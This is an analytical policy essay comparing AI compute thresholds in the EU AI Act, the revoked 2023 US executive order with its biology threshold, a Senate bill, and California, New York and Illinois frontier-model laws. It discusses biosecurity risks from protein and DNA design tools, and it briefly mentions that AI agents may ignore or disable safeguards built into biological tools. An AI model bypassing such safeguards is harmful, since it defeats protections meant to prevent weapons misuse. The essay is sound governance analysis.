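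Only one of these criteria has a figure. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex gives no weights or passing score, and the recital calls for an overall assessment. The Commission can therefore designate an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that wrote attack software as well as the leading models would be a good candidate based on its test results alone.

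Providers don't have to notify the Commission of a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission depends on its own monitoring, the scientific panel and complaints to find smaller models that may warrant designation. The reach criteria could also bring in models of no great ability. If 10,000 European accountancy firms signed up for a mediocre general-purpose model, the Commission could presume a high market impact and count it in favour of designation. Legislators may have wanted this, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach as well as danger, but it would be strange to require tests of whether such a model can help with weapons. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and Annex XIII supports that view.

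For a model designated on these criteria, the duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. If the developer failed to notify the Commission as required, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and it may be fined. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that has no new reasons but thinks the original decision was wrong can't use this procedure and would presumably have to go to court.

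### No published decisions so far

As of early December 2026, no public record appears to exist of a developer rebutting the presumption, or of the Commission rejecting an attempt or designating a model. The Commission has had the power to make these decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. Article 52 also requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but none seems to be available. In its July 2026 press release on enforcement, the Commission mentioned no such decisions and said that the Scientific Panel had only recently met for the first time.

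Some companies already have models in the systemic-risk class. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that the AI Office asked these companies additional questions in its August requests for information. Other developers may have persuaded the Commission to exclude their models without anyone else hearing of it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish its list of systemic-risk models but not its decisions or reasons, and a developer preparing a rebuttal today has no precedent to work from.

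### Companies that modify a systemic-risk model

If a company modifies another developer's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original model's training compute, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties. If it can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

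A third of the original model's compute is a lot of training. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or some $12 million of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative limit to treat large and small models alike, since a larger model needs more compute to train on the same amount of new data.

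That is a sensible measure of how much training a company has done, but a poor one of how much more dangerous the model has become. A company could use 1% of the original compute to train a model on virology data, or to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and stay far below the limit. Another could use 40% to improve the model's Finnish and Estonian and take on the full set of duties. Because compute is only an indicator of a significant change, the Commission could still pursue the first company, but the guidelines give no example of a small modification that counts as significant.

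The rule also leaves an apparent gap at the main threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below the threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The second company used only 22% of the original compute, so by the Commission's indicator it isn't the developer of the modified model. The first company didn't do the extra training, so it doesn't have to count it. Apparently neither has to notify. Had the second company added 3.5 × 10²⁴, it would have passed the one-third mark and had to notify, because the Commission counts the computation behind weights that a developer reuses.

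### Why a dangerous specialised model stays outside

Both routes in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model can't be classed as systemic-risk. The Commission couldn't designate a protein-design tool even if its developer had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it and tests showed that it designed deadlier toxins than any other system. The Commission may change the thresholds and rewrite Annex XIII, but these powers don't let it change the definition of a general-purpose model.

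*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that predicts and designs proteins, working with their sequence, three-dimensional shape and function. ESM3 doesn't produce human language, so it fails the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it. They find this perverse because Annex XIII names biological sequences and the Act's recitals name biological weapons.

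The contradiction is a little weaker than it looks, because a chatbot that could also read and write DNA would be general-purpose, and the words "biological sequences" would give the Commission a reason to designate it. That wording may have been meant for such hybrids. Still, anyone worried about engineered pathogens would be unlikely to cover the hybrid but leave out a more capable specialised tool.

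It is unclear whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to count as a case of under-inclusion. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools add little to the real risk. The gap exists either way, because a far more capable successor would be outside the class for the same reason.

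Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the AI Office could close the gap with new guidance, without new legislation. The office could state that "language" includes the language of proteins and DNA. Or it could use the exception for models that miss the criterion but are unusually general, and define what generality means within biology.

The first idea fits the text poorly, because the Commission singled out language for the wide range of abilities it brings, and a string of amino acids brings few outside biology. The second is more promising, because ESM3 performs several distinct tasks and the Act doesn't specify whether range within one field is enough. If it is, however, a large weather model that forecasts storms, floods and air quality might also qualify, and the Commission has said that weather models do not. Guidance limited to biology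 would avoid that conflict, but it would mean admitting that the concern is danger and not generality. Hopkins prefers general guidance because case-by-case decisions would miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office.

Neither reading would necessarily cover the version of ESM3 that is easiest to misuse. ESM3 models range from 1.4 to 98 billion parameters, and only the smallest is free to download. Qureshi and colleagues give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest model, to which Hopkins assigns 10²⁴. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for one pass over the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so reaching their total would take about 165 passes. The downloadable model is therefore probably below even the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. Counting proteins as language would cover the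 large version, which people can use only through the company's filtered service, but probably not the small one.

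## The 2023 American threshold for biology models and the tools beneath it

The United States once had a separate rule for biology models, which Europe's AI Act lacks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful AI models. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. For a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data", it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. (Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its biology rule remains the clearest attempt to give one scientific field its own compute threshold. Existing biology tools give a fair idea of what it would have covered and missed.

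### Why the biology threshold was lower

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that both thresholds were provisional and applied only until the Secretary of Commerce decided which models companies had to report. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) describes "dual-use foundation models" as having at least tens of billions of parameters. But the thresholds applied to "any model", so a smaller biology model could apparently qualify on compute alone.

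A company only had to report its development plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. It didn't need permission to release the model, which made a low threshold easier to justify.

The order doesn't explain the lower figure, but the likely reason is that biology models were much smaller than chatbots. In 2023, no known model had used 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and several of the largest biology models, including Meta's ESM2-15B, had used somewhere above 10²². A single threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have left out the entire field. The biology frontier was close to the 10²³ threshold, and Epoch AI counted over a dozen models within a factor of ten of that figure.

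Severity was another argument for a lower threshold. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that chatbots might help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible. On that view, a biology model deserves attention at a smaller size. The drafters may have agreed, because the size of the tools doesn't explain a threshold a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb, a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, would have given 10²⁴.

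### What "primarily" had to mean

Epoch AI reads "primarily" as more than half of the training data, which is the natural reading. Its example is Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters that took more than 10²³ operations to train. The training data included large collections of protein and gene sequences, but most of it was text, so Epoch AI concludes that the biology threshold probably did not apply. Halstead lists Galactica as one of three public models above 10²³ operations. Galactica did exceed that figure, but that alone would not have made it reportable.

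This reading left a wide gap between the two thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so all of these sequences would fit into 14% of its training data. The model's developer would not have had to report it under either threshold, even if it was better at biology than a smaller model that did have to be reported.

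*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the related complaint that a definition based on the share of biological data is easy to manipulate. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion protein tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the biology threshold. If the developer adds 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary English, proteins make up only 48% of the data. The model still learns from all the proteins, and the compute roughly doubles to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only the general threshold now applies, which is nearly 80 times higher. A developer might add the English without meaning to avoid the rule, since a protein model is more useful if it takes instructions in English.

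The term "sequence data" was also a problem. The early AlphaFold models learned from known three-dimensional protein structures as well as sequences, and it is unclear how a regulator would have weighed one against the other. Programs that design small drug molecules may use no biological sequences.

The share of training data that is biological is also a poor measure of danger. Only about 2% of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, a large public database, come from viruses. A model trained only on plant proteins would have entirely biological training data, while a general model could train on every published viral genome and still have mostly text in its training data. A threshold based on the absolute amount of biological data, or on data about pathogens, would have been harder to avoid by adding other data, but it would have required developers to sort their data much more carefully.

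### Models above the threshold

xTrimoPGLM-100B was the model that clearly crossed the threshold in 2024. *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a protein model designed to interpret existing proteins and generate new ones. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, which gives the 6 × 10²³ FLOP of the example above, or six times the threshold. Its developers were at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a biotechnology company based in China, so an American reporting order would have had little power over them.

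Other models have since passed 10²³ FLOP. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, gives AlphaFold 3's training compute as 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model that Europe's language requirement leaves out, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The usual formula gives a rough estimate of the compute used to train Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and NVIDIA says it was trained on 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. If each nucleotide counts as one token, the estimate is 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula was designed for language models with a standard architecture, which Evo 2 doesn't have, so the true figure may differ somewhat.

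| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Designs new proteins | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 470 times below | 470,000 times below |
| RoseTTAFold | Predicts protein structures | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 270 times below | 270,000 times below |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures of proteins and other molecules | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 times above | 720 times below |
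| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Interprets and generates proteins | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times above | 170 times below |
| ESM3, largest version | Predicts and designs proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times above | 93 times below |
| Evo 2, largest version | Interprets and designs DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times above | 46 times below |

None of these models comes near the general threshold, so without the special one the order would have covered no biology model at all.

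Whether the threshold wrongly includes the four models above 10²³ is a matter of judgement. All four are useful for research, and structure prediction in particular has become routine in drug discovery. AlphaFold 3 is the most plausible mistake, because it is only slightly above the threshold and Rivera thinks structure prediction probably carries less risk than designing new proteins.

Evo 2 exceeds the threshold by the widest margin, yet its developers were already doing much of what a regulator would want. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey, lists it as one of the few biology models whose developers assessed the risks before release. Evo 2's developers also left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data, but the effect of such filtering may not last. The developers of the original Evo had excluded viruses that infect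 animals and plants, and Rivera reports that the model was soon fine-tuned on the missing genomes. A notice to the government would have been a small burden in return for some warning of such fine-tuning.

The order might not have produced one, though, because its reporting duty applied to companies and the Arc Institute is a research institute. According to the same survey, universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, although companies lead among the best-known ones.

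The threshold also covered fewer models than its drafters might have expected. Epoch AI first found that the compute used to train biology models had grown eightfold to tenfold a year for six years. At ninefold a year, the largest training run would have grown from 6 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2023 to 10²⁶ by late 2025. But *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and then a notable slowdown, and the largest biology runs reported in Epoch AI's later survey are still around 10²⁴ FLOP.

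### Small tools that the threshold missed

RFdiffusion designs proteins that don't exist in nature, which Rivera considers riskier than predicting protein structures, as AlphaFold 3 does. Yet the order would have covered AlphaFold 3 and not RFdiffusion, which used less than a six-hundredth as much compute.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped much. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that training RoseTTAFold took eight chips, four weeks and about $10,000. RFdiffusion's training compute would cost about $150 on the newer chips that Heim and Koessler assume. A threshold low enough to include these tools would apply to ordinary university laboratories in dozens of countries, most of them doing harmless work.

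The provisional thresholds also didn't specify whether an adapted model's total included the compute used to train the original model. If only the fine-tuning compute counted, a fine-tuned version of even the largest biology model would have been far below the threshold. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's later survey, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those start from the ESM-2 family of protein models. As the history of Evo suggests, a little fine-tuning can add the ability that someone is worried about.

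The best-known demonstration of risk from a small specialised model comes from chemistry. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues tested whether drug-discovery software could be used to design poisons. According to Moulange and colleagues, it rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds that it predicted would be equally toxic. These were only predictions, and anyone seeking a weapon would still have to make and deliver the substance.

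Even so, this is a documented case of a small program with a harmless purpose and a dangerous ability, and neither of the order's thresholds would have covered it. The software was much too small for the general threshold. The biology threshold didn't apply at any size, because the software worked with small molecules, not biological sequences.

### Whether compute predicts concern

These examples could be unrepresentative, so surveys of the whole field are useful. The most relevant is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The researchers found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, and rated 57 of these in detail for what they could contribute to misuse, how mature they were and how easily people could get them (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

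RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber". The other 29 needed no immediate action, although all 57 were among the most advanced in their categories. Being at the frontier was therefore a poor guide to danger. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, so people can download and change them.

The obvious test is to compare these ratings with training compute, but outsiders can't do so because the index doesn't disclose which tools it rated, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. There is good reason to withhold the names, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them.

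Only a handful of biology models are publicly known to exceed 10²³ FLOP. Even if all four in the table were Red, nine of the 13 Red tools would be below the threshold, unless the index includes large models that the published lists miss. This rough estimate fits Zakaria's description of many of the tools as needing only modest compute and publicly available data.

Epoch AI is known for tracking compute, but its later survey reaches a similar view from the technical side. Compute estimates exist for only a small share of the survey's 1,196 models and range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The survey concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. Rivera gives an example from ProteinGym, a set of tests that includes predicting how mutations affect a protein. GEMME, which uses only a handful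 of simple parameters, ranked tenth among the 72 models with reported results, ahead of some much larger protein models.

Biology models that learn from sequences the way chatbots learn from text have improved a good deal with size. For example, xTrimoPGLM-100B does better than ESM2-15B on most tests. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold could make sense for this group, though they found little research on how ability grows with compute. The order's words "primarily biological sequence data" fit the group fairly well. The threshold was therefore a defensible measure of general ability in large sequence models, but a poor way to find the dangerous tools across the field.

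### Why red-teaming suits these tools poorly

Under the order, a developer whose model exceeded the threshold had to report its red-teaming results. This requirement is reasonable for a chatbot because the test creates no new knowledge about weapons. A tester asks the model for help with something dangerous, and an expert who already knows the answer judges whether the reply would have helped a novice.

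Halstead explains why this kind of testing fails for a biological tool. The worry is that the tool will produce new knowledge, such as the design of a more dangerous virus, so a successful test would itself create the hazard. Checking whether the design works would mean making and studying the virus, which is expensive and could be catastrophic. Testers also have less to probe, because most of these tools take a sequence or a structure and return another one, and don't hold conversations or refuse requests.

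Few developers attempt such tests. Epoch AI's later survey found that 2.3% of models had risk-related evaluations and 3.2% had safeguards of any kind. Most of the models in each group were chatbots. Among models other than the leading general-purpose ones, 1.4% had safeguards. Lack of money is probably part of the reason, since a university group that gives its code away has no budget for a security team.

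Halstead proposes a safer way to learn about tools, in which governments list dangerous abilities and then search the published literature for tools that have them, without running experiments. The Global Risk Index works in much this way, and RAND plans to turn it into a continuously updated observatory whose details only trusted governments could see. However, a literature review can find a tool only after its authors have described it, and by then anyone may have a copy.

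A developer can also test a model against results that laboratories have already published. ESM3's developers removed data on viruses and potentially dangerous proteins before they trained the version that anyone can download. Rivera reports that this version was much worse at predicting the fitness of viral variants than one trained on the full data. The comparison measured a worrying ability without anyone designing a virus. Researchers can also use harmless stand-ins. Zakaria describes a project in which AI models designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Both methods could give a regulator better evidence than the amount of compute used in training, though neither would prove that a tool is safe.

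### A Senate bill that named the fields but kept the higher threshold

In December 2024, a month before the order was revoked, senators introduced a bill that treated specialised models differently. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and accessible to people in the United States, if they were either general-purpose or built for output in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

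The list of fields describes what worried lawmakers better than "primarily biological sequence data" does. It includes chemistry, which the order's lower threshold left out, and it depends on what a model produces, so adding English text to the training data would make no difference. But because the bill joined the conditions with "and", the list could not bring in any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Probably no biology or chemistry model met this part of the definition. Evo 2 would have needed 46 times as much compute to qualify, and the drug-discovery software of 2022 was far below the threshold.

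The bill's coverage of specialised models would have been useful only for stopping the developer of a very large model from claiming that the model was too narrow to count. A company that trained a hacking model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could have made that claim under a rule limited to general-purpose models.

The duties on developers also make the high threshold easier to defend. Developers would have had to evaluate a covered model before release, and a new office could have reviewed it for up to 90 days and forbidden its release. Few people would want to impose that on a university group with a $10,000 protein model. However, the evaluation had to measure how much a model added to chemical, biological and other risks, compared with what a person could do without it. For a specialised biology model, that would again have raised the problem of testing for unknown pathogens.

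The bill, which lapsed without becoming law, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Congress would still have had to pass each change, whereas the 2023 order let the Secretary update its thresholds directly.

### What outlasted the order

The Commerce Department may have been planning to drop the biology threshold before the order was revoked. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for regular reporting to carry out the order. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the threshold for models as 10²⁶ operations, with no separate figure for biology. The department does not seem to have finalised the rule, and no later federal measure appears to have restored a 10²³ threshold.

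The part that survived, in altered form, concerns laboratories. Most people who want to turn a design into something physical order the DNA from a company. The Biden White House drew up guidelines for checking these orders against known dangerous sequences, and federal agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy only from companies that follow the guidelines. In September 2025, Rivera wrote that the framework was being revised under a later order from President Trump.

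Many developers of protein-design tools would rather have rules on synthesis than on their models. They argue that a design is harmless until someone makes it, and that finding one that works takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera accepts this for now but expects that better tools will require less testing. A major advantage of screening is that nobody has to decide which models are dangerous, because it applies equally to a sequence from Evo 2, RFdiffusion or a textbook.

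But screening has gaps. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them, and that this led to better software. Some companies don't screen their orders, and in June 2026 campaigners were still publishing open letters calling for mandatory screening.

### General agents that operate specialised tools

For years, the best protection against misuse of these tools was that they are hard to use. A user has to know which tool suits the task, prepare the input, write some code and interpret the output. Halstead judged that general-purpose AI could not yet do these things for a novice but might in future.

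That protection is weakening. In June 2026 RAND published tests of seven leading AI agents, general-purpose models that can carry out tasks with other software. RAND examined how well the agents chose a biological tool for a given task and how they handled two tools, ESM3 and EVEscape, the second of which predicts how viruses may mutate to escape immunity. The following month, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concluded from recent evaluations that agents can already do the early steps of choosing and operating tools.

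The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to lower the barrier to entry, because they let people without training use abilities that already exist. Agents may also increase the maximum possible harm, because experts can use them to combine several tools and improve designs faster. The Forum's brief adds that agents could rebuild tools with restricted access, or restore abilities that developers removed by filtering the data. Safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, since an agent may ignore or disable them. The brief is openly preliminary. Its main recommendation is that evaluators test agents and biological tools together, because tests of either one alone may miss what the two can do in combination. This recommendation is more notable because it comes from an industry body whose members sell the agents.

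Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they are poorly suited to an agent that uses other models as tools. Adding RFdiffusion's training compute to that of an agent trained with 10²⁶ operations would raise the total by about two parts in a million, however much RFdiffusion changed what the agent could do.

The general threshold offers some indirect protection. If a novice can use a biological tool only through a large commercial agent, the agent's developer is probably covered by whatever law applies to frontier models, and can watch for suspicious use of such tools. This protection fails when the agent is free to download. Someone could then run a capable open model and an open protein designer on their own machines, where both models might be below the thresholds and neither developer could see how they were used.

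## California's definition and the states that copied it

President Trump removed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from federal policy when he revoked the 2023 order, but it remains in state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American state law specifically for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted nearly the same definition.

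Anyone who trains a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute is a "frontier developer" with light duties. If the developer and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties.

SB 53, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, though no developer needs permission to release one. The report gives such facts as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries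 of the risks from models they use internally.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

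### The requirement that a model be general

A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A weather model or a protein-design model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not meet this definition. Excluding the weather model is surely right, and the Act's findings praise AI's potential for wildfire forecasting and climate science. But the protein-design model would also be outside the Act, as it is in Europe, no matter how dangerous its designs were.

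Both examples are still hypothetical. Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, and found none. It listed three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, but only as speculative entries without compute estimates. The generality condition may therefore not have excluded any model yet.

Video generators are also the hardest to classify. They learn from broad data, but a developer could argue that a model producing only video is not designed for general output. Their classification matters less in California than in Europe, where systemic risk includes harmful manipulation. Under California's list of incidents, the risk assessment for a video generator would probably be short.

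The word "designed" creates a different problem because it refers to the developer's purpose, whereas Europe's definition depends on the generality a model displays and the tasks it can do. Suppose a security company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on code and technical writing and sells it only for finding software flaws. Customers might discover that it does dozens of other things well, but the company could argue that it never designed the model for those uses. California has no counterpart to the European Commission's guidelines, so a court might have to decide what the three phrases mean.

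The Act covers specialised tools indirectly, when a frontier model operates them, because it excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm.

### Capable models below the compute threshold

The clearest evidence that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold misses capable general models is an analysis of the bill by the legislature's own staff. *SB 53* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. At least two of the four probably fall outside the bill's definition. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the threshold, and the top of its estimated range only reaches 10²⁶. DeepSeek R1 is not on Epoch AI's list of models above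 10²⁵.

The same analysis uses drug-discovery software as an example of the dangers of frontier models. It reports that the software, which researchers repurposed to design poisons in 2022, generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. The software was neither general nor large, so it fails the first two conditions, and its developers would have had nothing to report under the Act.

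Developers of covered models also make smaller models that fall outside the definition. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI may publish a report on such a model, but the Act doesn't require one, even from a large frontier developer.

#### Which later training counts

The total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training can push a model over the threshold even if the first run did not. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and so has a frontier model. Counting later training makes the definition harder to evade, but it removes some of the certainty that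 is supposed to be compute's main advantage. A developer may know its planned pre-training total to within a few percent but not how much reinforcement learning it will want a year later.

The law is less clear when a different company does the later training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another adds 4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.02 × 10²⁶. The counting rule adds the original run to whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the first company used only 98% of that amount and the second only 4%.

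If the original training run always counted against whoever modified the model, a student who used a laptop to fine-tune a free model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would become a frontier developer. Legislators can hardly have meant that, so the narrower reading seems more likely. Under that reading, however, someone could fine-tune the same model on virology data without taking on any duty. Cooley advises companies that retrain or fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered, which suggests it does not consider the matter settled.

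### The revenue line

Revenue determines only how heavy a frontier developer's duties are. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still be a frontier developer even if it had never sold anything. It would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk or summarise any assessments. Even if its model were the most dangerous in the world, the compulsory documents could contain little more than a release date, a list of languages and a contact address.

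The definition can also cover companies with weak models, because the revenue need not come from AI. A retailer with sales of $600 million that trained a mediocre model above the compute threshold would have all the duties of a leading laboratory. Affiliates' revenue counts too, but only where there is control. A laboratory's total therefore includes the revenue of a technology giant that owns it, but not of one that holds a minority stake without control.

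The test also lags behind a company's growth, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company with revenues of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028. This delay could matter because fast-growing companies are a likely source of new frontier models.

The case for the revenue line is that the duties cost money and the test is easy to apply. A company knows its revenue before it starts training, and outsiders can often check it. The Act's findings state the aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue works well for that purpose because it indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure a model's abilities.

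### How the definition narrowed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to fewer developers in some respects and more in others. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June 2024 version covered any AI model, general-purpose or not, that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. At the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to be covered.

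Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that computing performance per dollar will grow about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 million in the cost condition would pay for roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Starting in 2027, a proposed state body could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million. Lowering the compute threshold therefore would not have brought a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train under the definition.

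The definition also dealt with modified models. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP produced a new covered model, while using less produced a "covered model derivative". The original developer still had to take reasonable precautions against misuse of a derivative, and so would have been responsible for the model in the virology example. SB 53 has no category for derivatives.

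The duties in SB 1047 were much heavier. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down, and from 2028 they would have needed audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to both kinds of error. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and said the bill would impose strict standards on basic functions whenever a large system performed them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the same compute figure and adds the generality condition, so it covers fewer specialised models than the bill he rejected. Its lighter duties address his objection about large systems reasonably well, since making a harmless model's developer publish a page of facts does little harm, but they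 don't address his warning about smaller models.

Late amendments in September 2025 narrowed SB 53 further. The Assembly committee attributes the changes to opponents' concerns:

- The revenue line for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

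SB 1047 would have let a regulator change the compute figures itself. SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, and the legislature must pass a new law to change the figures. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York started from a definition closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered any AI model above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost more than $100 million in computing, along with some models distilled from one. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

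Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's memorandum, which objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the definitions with California's almost word for word. The new text is arguably less specific about which models it covers, because it uses the phrases "broad data set" and "generality of output" instead of a dollar figure.

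The change removed some systems from the definition and added others. A weather or protein-design model above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost $110 million was a frontier model under the first version but isn't under the second. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on computing but had no revenue went from full coverage to the lighter tier. A company with $600 million in revenue and one $80 million model above the threshold went from no coverage to the heavier tier.

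| Law or bill | Models covered | Who has the main duties | How the definition can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Any AI model above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; large fine-tunes of one | Every developer of a covered model | Regulator could change compute figures from 2027 |
| SB 53, California | Foundation models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | New law, with official advice each year from 2027 |
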